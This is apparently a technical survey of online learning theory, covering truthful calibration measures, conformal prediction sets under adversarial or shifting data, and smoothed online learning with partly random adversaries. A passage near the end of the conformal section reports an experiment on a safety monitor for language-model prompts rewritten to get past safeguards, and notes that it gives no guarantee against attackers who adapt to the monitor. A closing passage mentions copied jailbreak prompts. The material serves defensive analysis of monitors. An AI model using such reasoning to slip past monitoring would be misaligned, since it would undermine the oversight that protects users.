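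Squared error rewards honesty but doesn't measure calibration, since an honest forecaster of fair coin flips has an average squared error of 0.25 however long the record is. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a measure that treats nearby forecasts as nearly equal and averages the calibration error over random subsets of the days. Each subset leaves out about half of the days, so a lie on one day can no longer reliably cancel bad luck on another. Under this measure, the error of honest forecasts is at most a constant factor times that of the best dishonest ones. A low error still doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, because one who knows nothing can keep the error to order √T against any adversary.

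*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a calibration measure can be exactly truthful when all forecasts are due before any outcome is known. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that this is impossible when outcomes arrive one at a time and the measure must also separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose coin flips decide whether it rains on each of the first 20 days, and the next 20 days are certain to be rainy. There is a chance of about one in a million that the first 20 days are all dry. An honest forecaster would then have twenty 50% forecasts without any rain, followed by twenty correct forecasts of 100%, while someone who said 50% every day would look perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the days and favours calibrated records would reward lying in this case,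 and Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take the order into account.

They also show that the reward for lying can be tiny. Their measure subtracts an allowance for luck from the calibration error and adds a small multiple of the squared error. The most a forecaster can gain by lying, as a share of the total error, then shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days. The allowance also hides real miscalibration that is smaller than the allowance, so the measure can detect small errors only over a long record.

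## Conformal prediction sets without exchangeable data

A forecaster can give a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and promise that the set will contain the true answer 90% of the time. The fraction of sets that do is called the *coverage*. Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into such sets, and a poor model makes them larger without weakening the guarantee. The original guarantee requires exchangeable data. Later versions work on any sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, but guarantee much less about each set.

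### Ranking the next error

*Split conformal prediction* trains the model on one part of the data and calibrates the prediction sets on another. Suppose a navigation app predicts travel times, and its errors on nine trips outside its training data were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15 minutes. To cover 80% of trips, the app uses the eighth smallest error, 9 minutes, as its margin. If it predicts 30 minutes for the next trip, its prediction set is 21 to 39 minutes.

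The method works with any *score* that is higher for answers that fit the model's prediction less well. With N calibration scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but the app has only nine errors, so its set would have to include every possible travel time.

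The argument uses exchangeability in only one step, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) call the crucial observation in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If the ten trips are exchangeable and no errors tie, the next trip's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is at most 9 minutes exactly when it is one of the eight smallest, which has probability 8/10.

A user who picks trips after seeing the sets breaks this step. If the user finds a mountain road where the app is always off by 20 minutes and asks only about that road, the new error ranks tenth every time and coverage is zero. Adding each new error to the calibration data would not help if the user found a slightly worse road each time, because every error would be larger than all the earlier ones and every set based on those would miss.

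Even with exchangeable data, the 80% is an average over all inputs. *Conformal factuality* methods remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers so that a chosen share of the answers are factual. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated one such method on questions about inventions and landmarks together. That method met its target overall but not in each category, while the paper's own method came close to the target in both categories.

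Coverage on open-ended questions is also limited because a set can contain only answers that the model has generated. If the sampled answers include no acceptable one for 15% of questions, no threshold can give more than 85% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore first estimates the lowest miss rate that a given number of samples allows, and does not guarantee a lower one. Both methods calibrate on held-out questions, so neither guarantee applies when a user rewords questions after seeing the answers.

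### Widening the set after a miss

Gibbs and Candès's method, *adaptive conformal inference*, corrects itself after each round. It keeps a miss level a, which usually starts at the target miss rate α, and builds each set to cover a fraction 1 − a of past scores. When the true answer arrives, it updates the level:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g(\alpha - m_t),$$

where m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and g is the step size. With a 10% target and g = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.1 points, which narrows the next set slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss.

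The level always stays between −g and 1 + g. If it falls below 0, the set includes every answer, so the next round is a hit and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level falls.

Now add up the updates over T rounds. Each intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$a_{T+1} - a_1 = g\,(\alpha T - \text{number of misses}).$$

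The left side can't be larger than max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g in either direction. Dividing by gT gives

$$\left|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + g}{gT}.$$

This argument involves no probability, so the bound holds even if an adversary sees each set before choosing the answer. With a₁ = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target over the first 1,000 rounds and within 0.91 percentage points over the first 10,000.

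Most of that margin is on the cautious side, with fewer misses than the target. The level starts at 0.1 and can't go below −0.01, so the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 11, but it can fall short by up to 91. After 1,000 rounds, the miss rate is between 0.9% and 11.1%. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the prediction sets vary more from round to round. With g = 0.1, the margin after 1,000 rounds is one percentage point, but a single miss moves the level from 10% to 1%.

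Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with g = 0.005. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With the fixed level, coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility fell during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500-trading-day windows, stayed within the range expected if misses occurred at random 10% of the time. Gibbs and Candès report that it also did well on the other eight stocks.

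### What the average leaves out

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that a forecaster can get 90% coverage by "cheating": it gives every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth. This works against any adversary and requires no data.

Misses can also be concentrated in a small group of users. If 10% of a speech recogniser's users have an unusual accent, its prediction sets can miss the right answer for all of them, include it for everyone else and still have 90% coverage.

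Misses can also cluster in one bad period. During a long calm stretch, when even tiny sets contain the answer, the miss level can climb towards 1. With g = 0.01, it would then take more than 100 misses in a row to bring the level down to 0. Because the sum of updates can start from any round, it also gives a bound of (1 + 2g)/(gW) for every window of W rounds. This bound is 10.2 points for 1,000 rounds, but for 100 rounds it is 102 points, which guarantees nothing.

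The 90% guarantee holds only on average over the stream, not for any single prediction. A doctor who receives a set of diagnoses for one patient can't conclude that the set has a 90% chance of containing the true one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one for this reason.

### Coverage within groups and thresholds

Bastani and colleagues require 90% coverage separately on the rounds that use each threshold. The cheating forecaster fails this requirement because its full sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have 0%. Bastani and colleagues also require 90% coverage within each group on a list fixed in advance, such as age groups or people with a certain medical history, and these groups may overlap. Coverage that meets both requirements at once is called *multivalid*.

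The MVP algorithm randomises between nearby thresholds, much as a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising between neighbouring forecasts. For the groups that contain the current input, it finds two neighbouring ranges of thresholds, one where its sets have covered too often and one where they have covered too rarely. It then picks at random between two thresholds on either side of the boundary. The scores must not pile up on a single value. If every score were exactly 0.4, for example, any threshold would cover either always or never. Adding a little noise to the scores avoids this.

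For a combination of group and threshold range that comes up n times, the coverage error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which is the size of deviation that chance alone causes. But the constants in the bound are so large that, with 20 groups and 40 threshold ranges, the theorem guarantees nothing about a combination until it has come up several million times. Bastani and colleagues think this is a weakness of their proof, not of the algorithm, and their experiments support this view.

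One experiment used 20 years of prices for the chip maker AMD, with noise added to the returns on every second day, every third day and so on up to every twentieth. Adaptive conformal inference had nearly 90% coverage overall but fell short by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points on many of these groups of days. MVP's coverage was close to 90% on all of them.

In another experiment, the scores rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5 over 5,283 rounds. If the score is the distance from a point prediction, a threshold q gives an interval of width 2q. Adaptive conformal inference produced intervals with an average width of 1.839, compared with 0.526 for MVP. The average would have been 0.5 if every interval had been just wide enough to include the true answer.

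Adaptive conformal inference did badly because it takes its thresholds from past scores, and each new score was higher than all of them. Only the set of all possible answers could contain the correct one, so the method had to give that set most of the time to reach 90% coverage, much like the cheating forecaster.

### Changing the step size

A variant avoids that problem by updating the threshold itself, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a hit. With a step of 0.005, the threshold could rise by up to 0.0045 per round, while the scores in that experiment rose by about 0.0001. The threshold would therefore stay close to the scores, and summing the updates as before gives a miss rate of about 12%. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023), which adapts ideas from control engineering, calls this update the "quantile tracker".

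With a fixed step, the threshold never converges, even if the data are i.i.d. and the model doesn't change. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the method then returns empty sets and full sets infinitely often. The paper's experiments used scores between 0 and 1 and a fixed step of 0.05, so each miss raised the threshold by 0.045. A few misses in a row, by chance, are enough to make a set far too wide.

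They propose steps that shrink over time, such as t^(−0.6) in round t. On i.i.d. data with a fixed model, the threshold then converges to the right value. On arbitrary data, the long-run miss rate is still within

$$\frac{B + \eta_1}{\eta_T\, T}$$

of the target, where B is the highest possible score and η_t is the step in round t. With B = 1, this is 5.0 points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.21 for the fixed step of 0.05.

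Smaller steps also slow recovery from a sudden change. If the threshold must rise by 0.3 after round 10,000, the decaying method needs 84 misses in a row, whereas the fixed step needs seven. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the step grow again when the data seem to have shifted. The bound still shrinks as long as the step grows rarely enough.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster knows the distribution of i.i.d. data, and each of its sets has exactly a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over a million rounds, its number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with g = 0.01 always keeps the number within 91 of the target, so it has to change some sets that already had the right coverage to offset random variation in the misses.

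Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a method can keep its long-run coverage error to at most order 1/√T on every sequence and still do as well as split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. Any faster rate makes the individual sets worse. Their method runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to exceed the limit. On i.i.d. data, the gaps between each set's true chance of coverage and 90% add up to order √T, compared with order T^(3/4) for decaying steps that meet the same limit. If the constants are set to 1, the average gap over 10,000 rounds is one percentage point for their method and ten for decaying steps.

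Some methods aim to do well in every time window, not just over the whole record. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention several that change their step size as the data shift, including *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), mostly to obtain guarantees about regret. Correct coverage in every window wouldn't rule out the cheating forecaster, which has exactly 90% coverage in every window of ten rounds. Measuring regret can reveal the problem if the loss depends on how far the threshold is from the score. The usual loss for a 90% target is 0.9 for each unit by which the threshold is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high, so giving full sets when the scores are low leads to a large loss.

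### How large the sets have to be

None of these coverage guarantees limits the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies outcomes between 0 and 1 and compares a method's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have met the coverage target in hindsight.

For exchangeable sequences, a method can, with high probability, use intervals no longer than that one (or than a chosen minimum length). Its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most order √(log T / T).

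No method can come close to this for arbitrary sequences. Suppose the target is 50% coverage, and the answers in the first half of the sequence are spread between 0 and 0.001. In the second half, they either spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.000001. The best fixed interval is at most 0.001 long in the first case and 0.000001 in the second.

During the first half, a forecaster can't tell whether the answers will later shrink or spread out. Covering the first half takes intervals of about 0.001, and if the answers then shrink, these intervals alone make the average length about 500 times the best. A forecaster who skips the first half has to cover all of the second to reach 50% coverage, and if the answers spread out, the average length is again about 500 times the best.

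The way out is to accept more misses. Srinivas's algorithm keeps one interval until it has missed too often, then replaces it with a multiple of the shortest interval that would have been acceptable so far. If its intervals may be up to μ times as long as the best one, and w is the minimum length, its number of misses is at most of order

$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{\log \mu}\,(\alpha T + 1).$$

When w is one millionth and μ = 5, the fraction is about 8.6. A 1% target could then lead to a miss rate of around 9%, up to a constant factor, and a 10% target would give almost no guarantee. The algorithm is deterministic and works against an adaptive adversary. Srinivas also proves that no method can do much better, even against an oblivious adversary.

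Any method whose coverage approaches the target on every sequence, including adaptive conformal inference, must therefore sometimes use intervals far longer than the best fixed one. No single method is optimal for both arbitrary and i.i.d. sequences either. When the target miss rate is small, a method that limits interval length on arbitrary sequences must miss at several times that rate on some i.i.d. sequences. Gui and colleagues' method is nearly optimal in both settings only because they judge it by coverage, not length.

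### When the true answer stays hidden

Every update described so far requires the true answer after each round. A lender who turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and a company that filters prompts for a language model rarely has a person check the filter's decisions. Without the true answer, adaptive conformal inference has no hit or miss to update on. Treating all missing answers as hits, with g = 0.01, would raise the miss level from 10% to 100% in 900 rounds and shrink the sets to nothing. If they were treated as misses instead, the sets would include every possible answer after 12 rounds.

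Prediction sets can be calibrated before deployment, without later updates. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives group and threshold guarantees for sets deployed without labels, but the calibration data must represent future cases. A learner can also update from partial feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies an adversarial setting in which the learner receives the true answer only if its prediction set contains that answer.

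*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that no deployed set ever gets feedback. In each round, the learner either gives a set or asks for the true answer, for example by passing the case to a human expert. The algorithm asks in a random fraction of rounds, about T^(−1/3). Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done in that round, and the algorithm gives it extra weight to make up for the rounds when it didn't ask. It then favours thresholds that would have covered the answer with small sets.

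For a coverage parameter β and |M| possible thresholds, the expected coverage is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|} + 1}{T^{1/3}},$$

with every request for an answer counted as a miss. With 32 thresholds, the shortfall can be 22 points after 10,000 rounds and 4.7 points after a million. Adaptive conformal inference, which sees every answer, has a margin of 0.91 points after 10,000.

Skalse and colleagues tried this on a safety monitor that sorts language-model prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, had an accuracy of 79% on those and 59% on prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. They ran their algorithm on 6,404 rewritten prompts, with β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds. It queried the true class about 5% of the time, and its coverage was 72% of all prompts, or about 76% of those for which it gave a set. The sets contained three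 of the 14 classes on average. With only eight thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the sets contained almost six classes.

The theorem guaranteed only about 48% coverage for the run with 64 thresholds, so the algorithm did much better than required. But the theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, and the rewritten prompts came from a fixed data set. Neither the guarantee nor the experiment covers attackers who change their prompts after seeing what the monitor lets through.

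## Adversaries whose inputs must be partly random

In the threshold game, an adaptive adversary can force endless mistakes because it places every input exactly where it wants. Many real inputs are less exact. Sensors add noise, for example, and applicants can't fully control their exam scores. *Smoothed online learning* gives the adversary imperfect aim of this kind. In each round the adversary sees everything that has happened so far and chooses a probability distribution P, and the input is a random draw from P. For every set of inputs A, the distribution must satisfy

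$$P(A) \le \frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma},$$

where μ is a fixed *base distribution* and σ is a number between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, the adversary has to use the base distribution every time, so the inputs are i.i.d. As σ approaches 0, its aim becomes almost exact. Suppose the base is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.01. The adversary can then put all its probability on an interval of length 0.01, but an interval of length 0.001 can get at most 10%.

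This condition lets a developer apply an ordinary test result to hostile inputs. If a fixed model makes no errors on 10,000 random draws from the base distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If σ is 0.01, an adversary who knows where the failures are can make the model fail in at most 3% of rounds. If σ is 0.0001, the limit is above 100%, so the test gives no guarantee.

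The idea comes from research on running times. The simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. Spielman and Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* to explain such cases (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021, *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*). In their model, an adversary picks any input, which is then perturbed slightly at random. Rakhlin and others brought smoothed adversaries into online learning in 2011, but left open whether a finite VC dimension is enough for low regret when the adversary is adaptive.

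### Bisection with imperfect aim

In the threshold game, the learner already knows the answer for every input outside the gap between the highest known yes and the lowest known no. If the learner predicts as if the cut-off were in the middle of this gap, each mistake at least halves the gap, so after 20 mistakes it is less than a millionth of its original length.

An adversary that can choose its inputs exactly can continue as before. If its inputs must be partly random, with a uniform base and σ = 0.01, each one lands in a gap this small with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 rounds, that means about one more hit on average, so the learner makes at most about 21 mistakes on average, instead of 10,000. If σ were a thousand times smaller, the limit would rise only to about 31.

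### Hiding the adversary's inputs in a random sample

This calculation assumes that some cut-off fits every label. Haghtalab and colleagues also cover any class with a finite VC dimension, and the case where no rule fits every label. Their main tool is a *coupling*, which generates the adversary's inputs together with a larger set of i.i.d. draws.

Suppose the adversary wants a random input from a set S with base probability σ = 0.01. We can first draw k inputs from the base distribution. If any are in S, we pick one of those at random as the adversary's input. If none are, we draw one from S separately. Either way, the result has exactly the distribution the adversary wanted. The separate draw is needed only with probability (1 − σ)^k = 0.99^k. The same method works for every distribution that the density condition allows, because each is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets with base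 probability at least σ.

In the next round the adversary may choose a new set based on everything so far, but the next k draws don't depend on that choice. Over T rounds, the chance of ever needing a separate draw is at most T(1 − σ)^k. With T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, k = 1,375 keeps this chance below 1%. The adversary's 10,000 inputs are then almost certainly all among about 14 million i.i.d. draws.

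To use this fact, the learner replaces the class with a finite list of rules. Every rule in the class must agree with some rule on the list except on a set of base probability at most ε. For cut-offs under a uniform base, a list of a million evenly spaced cut-offs gives ε = one millionth. The learner then runs *Hedge*, which gives each rule on the list a weight, lowers the weight when the rule makes a mistake, and predicts with a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge makes at most about 263 more mistakes on average than the best rule on the list.

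That rule may be worse than the best cut-off overall, but the two differ only on inputs between two neighbouring cut-offs on the list. In each of these million intervals, the density condition allows an average of about one input over 10,000 rounds. An adaptive adversary might try to crowd its inputs into whichever interval already has the most, but even the fullest interval contains only about 35 of the 14 million i.i.d. draws. Unless the coupling fails, it therefore contains at most about 35 of the adversary's inputs, and the regret is at most about 300, or three extra mistakes per hundred rounds.

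Earlier bounds for adaptive adversaries depended on the *bracketing number*, another measure of how rich a class is, which can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. The usual proof of a VC-dimension bound pairs each input with a hypothetical second draw and swaps the two at random, which works if the inputs are independent. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that if the adversary is adaptive, each swap changes its later choices, so after t rounds there are 2^t possible versions of the next input. The proof then gives only the trivial bound, which allows the learner to be wrong in every round.

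For a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{Td\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}} + d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With d = 10, 100,000 rounds and constants set to 1, this is about 3,900 for σ = 0.01 and 4,500 for σ = 0.0001. An adversary with a hundred times better aim therefore raises the bound by only about 16%.

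They also show that the logarithm of 1/σ is unavoidable. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 1/σ equal intervals and only rules that treat all points in an interval alike are considered, it doesn't matter where in an interval the input falls. The adversary can choose any one interval, so the game is the original threshold game on a grid of 1/σ points.

### Learners who do not know the base distribution

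The learner's list of evenly spaced cut-offs works because the base is uniform. In ordinary statistics, a learner doesn't need to know the population's distribution, but most early work on smoothed adversaries assumed that the learner knew the base or could sample from it. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) notes that a logarithmic dependence on σ is impossible without this knowledge, even with unlimited computing time.

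Suppose σ is 0.01 and the adversary prepares 990 bisection points. It chooses their labels in advance by coin flips and puts each point in the middle of the range of cut-offs that fit the earlier labels. The base distribution gives each of these points a probability of 0.1% and the remaining 1% to a familiar point whose label the learner knows. The adversary may then show any one bisection point with a probability of up to 10% per round. It spends ten rounds on each bisection point, showing it with 10% probability in each round and showing the familiar point otherwise.

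Each bisection point has a 65% chance of appearing at least once, and the first time it appears the learner can only guess its label. The learner therefore makes about 320 mistakes on average in 9,900 rounds. A learner who knew the base would know all 990 points beforehand. By always predicting what most of the remaining cut-offs predict, it would make at most nine mistakes. (The attack needs numbers with nearly a thousand binary digits.)

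Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gives an algorithm called R-Cover whose regret is at most of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. It needs to know neither the base nor σ. The paper also proves that for some classes of VC dimension d, every learner can be forced to make at least

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\frac{dT(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}},\ \frac{T}{24}\right)$$

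mistakes on average, even when one rule in the class is perfect. For d = 1, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, that is 83 mistakes.

Later work found similar increases in regret in other problems. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, studied numerical prediction under squared error and proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. For linear predictors with at least two features, regret grows like √T whenever σ is below 1, but only logarithmically with i.i.d. inputs. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, studied probability forecasts under a loss with no upper limit. Even though they assume that some forecaster in the class gives the true probabilities, not knowing the base can make the problem harder, and for some classes their bound again grows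 like √(dT/σ).

### Algorithms that can actually run

Most of these guarantees come from methods that require too much computation to run on large problems. With a known base, d = 10, σ = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds, the standard bound on the size of the learner's list is about 10^61 rules. Chen and Yu's algorithm keeps (2T + 1)^T hypotheses for T rounds, or about 10^230 for 100 rounds. They describe it as a proof of what is possible, without regard to computation.

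Researchers therefore look for methods that use ordinary training as a building block. They assume that a program can find the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, which standard training does at least approximately, and they count how many times the learner has to run it. When inputs are fully adversarial, such a program isn't enough to make online learning efficient, even for a finite class of rules.

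A learner that always uses the rule with the fewest errors so far fails if the adversary chooses the labels, even when there is only one possible input. The learner predicts whichever label has been more common, and the adversary reveals the other one. The labels stay almost evenly split, so a fixed answer would be right about half of the time, but the learner is always wrong. With only one possible input, σ is 1, so randomness in the inputs can't help.

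*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding random noise to the training objective. In every round, the learner draws a new normally distributed number for each past example, adds it to that example's influence, and trains once. In the single-input case, the noise after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 100 labels. One more label then changes the probability of either prediction by at most about 0.4 percentage points, so the adversary can no longer tell which prediction the learner will make.

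This is the first efficient method that works with an unknown base and arbitrary labels. Its regret is at most of order d√(T/σ), which is √d times the best possible. The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and 100,000 rounds, with constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors left out of the last two rows.

| Learner | Regret bound, σ = 0.01 | Regret bound, σ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the base distribution | 3,900 | 4,500 |
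| Does not know it, unlimited computing | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Does not know it, trains once per round | 32,000 | 316,000 |

A bound of 100,000 or more guarantees nothing here, because the learner can't make more mistakes than there are rounds. Chen and Yu report that Buzaglo and Hazan removed the extra factor of √d, up to logarithmic factors, for classification with i.i.d. inputs and adversarial labels. Researchers don't yet know whether an efficient method can do the same for smaller σ.

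### Other limits on the adversary

The density condition is stricter than learning requires. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, let the adversary choose from any given collection of distributions and ask which collections allow the average regret to shrink towards zero. They show that classes of finite VC dimension are still learnable if the limit μ(A)/σ is replaced with any function of μ(A) that goes to zero as μ(A) does. For example, a limit of √μ(A) lets the adversary put probability 0.1% on a set whose base probability is one in a million. Against an oblivious adversary, the limit only needs to apply to sets of inputs on which two rules in the class disagree.

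More generally, learnability depends on whether the adversary can keep putting at least some fixed probability on regions where the remaining rules disagree. For linear rules, this reduces to the threshold game, and a collection of distributions is learnable exactly when thresholds are learnable along every direction in feature space.

Noise in only some features is therefore not enough to guarantee learning. Suppose a lender uses linear rules on age and income, and an adversary can't control applicants' ages but can set their incomes exactly. The adversary can then ignore age and play the threshold game on income. But if every direction has enough noise, one algorithm learns linear rules under all the learnable collections without knowing which one the adversary uses. Blanchard and Kpotufe mostly study whether learning is possible, not how fast it is, and their general procedures are not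 efficient.

### Abstention, weaker comparisons and simulators

Another option is to let the learner abstain. Suppose a fixed cut-off gives all the correct labels, and an adversary inserts inputs into an i.i.d. stream. The learner abstains whenever an input falls between the highest known yes and the lowest known no, so it never makes a mistake. After n i.i.d. inputs, the next one falls in this gap with a probability of at most 2/(n + 1), because it must be the closest of all n + 1 to the cut-off on its side, and at most two inputs can be. Over 10,000 i.i.d. inputs, the learner abstains on at most about 20 on average. Correctly labelled inputs from the adversary can only narrow the gap. But the learner may abstain on every one of those, so this approach helps only if abstaining on hostile inputs does little harm.

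Another option is to compare the learner with a weaker competitor. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, count a competing rule as correct only if it would still be right after any change of up to γ in the input. No randomness is necessary, and the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{Td\,\ln\frac{eN}{d}},$$

where N is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover all possible inputs. For cut-offs between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 269 when γ is 0.001 and 376 when it is a millionth.

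The guarantee implies little about accuracy in the threshold game. If the labels are coin flips, bisection brings the inputs within 0.001 of the true cut-off after about ten rounds. Under the stricter count, a competing cut-off that close is wrong every time. One farther away gives all these inputs the same label, so it is wrong about half of the time. The learner can therefore have low regret while doing no better than guessing.

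In *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues give the learner a program that generates inputs like the real ones. Each input may depend on earlier inputs in any way, as today's weather depends on yesterday's, as long as the program can realistically continue a given sequence. The regret is then at most of order √(dT(1 + D)), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the simulator is from the real process. If the simulator gives typical real sequences a twentieth of their true probability, D is about 3 and the bound is about twice as large as for a perfect simulator.

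Even a perfect simulator isn't enough to learn some classes of VC dimension 1 if it can only generate complete sequences, not continue a given one, and no rule in the class labels every input correctly. The simulator results also assume that the correct labelling rule and the process that generates the inputs are both fixed before the learner starts. Inputs can depend on each other but not on the learner's predictions, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who adapt to those predictions.

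Sometimes a learner can obtain future inputs in advance. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (Raman, Xie and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a building manager who forecasts energy use from occupancy schedules and weather forecasts. In the threshold game, a learner who knew all 10,000 inputs in advance would make at most 13 mistakes, because the inputs distinguish only 10,001 cut-offs. The paper's method also accepts imperfect predictions of future inputs. Its guarantee weakens as the predictions get worse, but is never weaker than the ordinary worst-case guarantee.

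### Which inputs are random enough

Physical measurements are the best candidates for smoothness. Suppose an adversary picks a target between 0 and 1 for each measurement, and the result is that target plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the most favourable base distribution, σ is about 0.2 for one measurement and shrinks by a factor of five with each further independent measurement, reaching about 10^−7 for ten and 10^−70 for a hundred. Such small values are tolerable if the learner knows the base distribution, because the bound then depends only on the logarithm of 1/σ, but otherwise they make the guarantee useless.

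Voitovych and colleagues make the same point about simulated physical systems, where using smoothness directly gives bounds that grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their simulator method avoids this because a few parameters describe how such a system changes.

A user who types a prompt has no such noise and can send one exact string with probability 1, so σ can't be larger than that string's probability under the base distribution. If the string makes up a billionth of ordinary traffic, σ is at most a billionth. Copied jailbreak prompts, file uploads and most web forms are exact in this sense.

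A developer can add the noise instead. If a system takes scores between 0 and 1 and shifts each one by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction before deciding, σ is about 0.02 and the developer knows the base. The regret guarantee then compares the learner with the best rule for the shifted scores, and that rule may be wrong for people near the boundary. Text is harder to protect this way, because changing a random word can change the correct answer.

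The theorems take σ as given, so a developer would have to estimate it to know what they guarantee. A developer can sometimes tell from traffic records that σ is small. For example, if one string makes up 5% of a day's prompts but only a millionth of the base distribution, and every prompt that day came from the same distribution, then σ was at most 0.00002. But the developer can't conclude from records that σ is large without further assumptions, because the next attacker may target a set of inputs too small to have appeared in past traffic.
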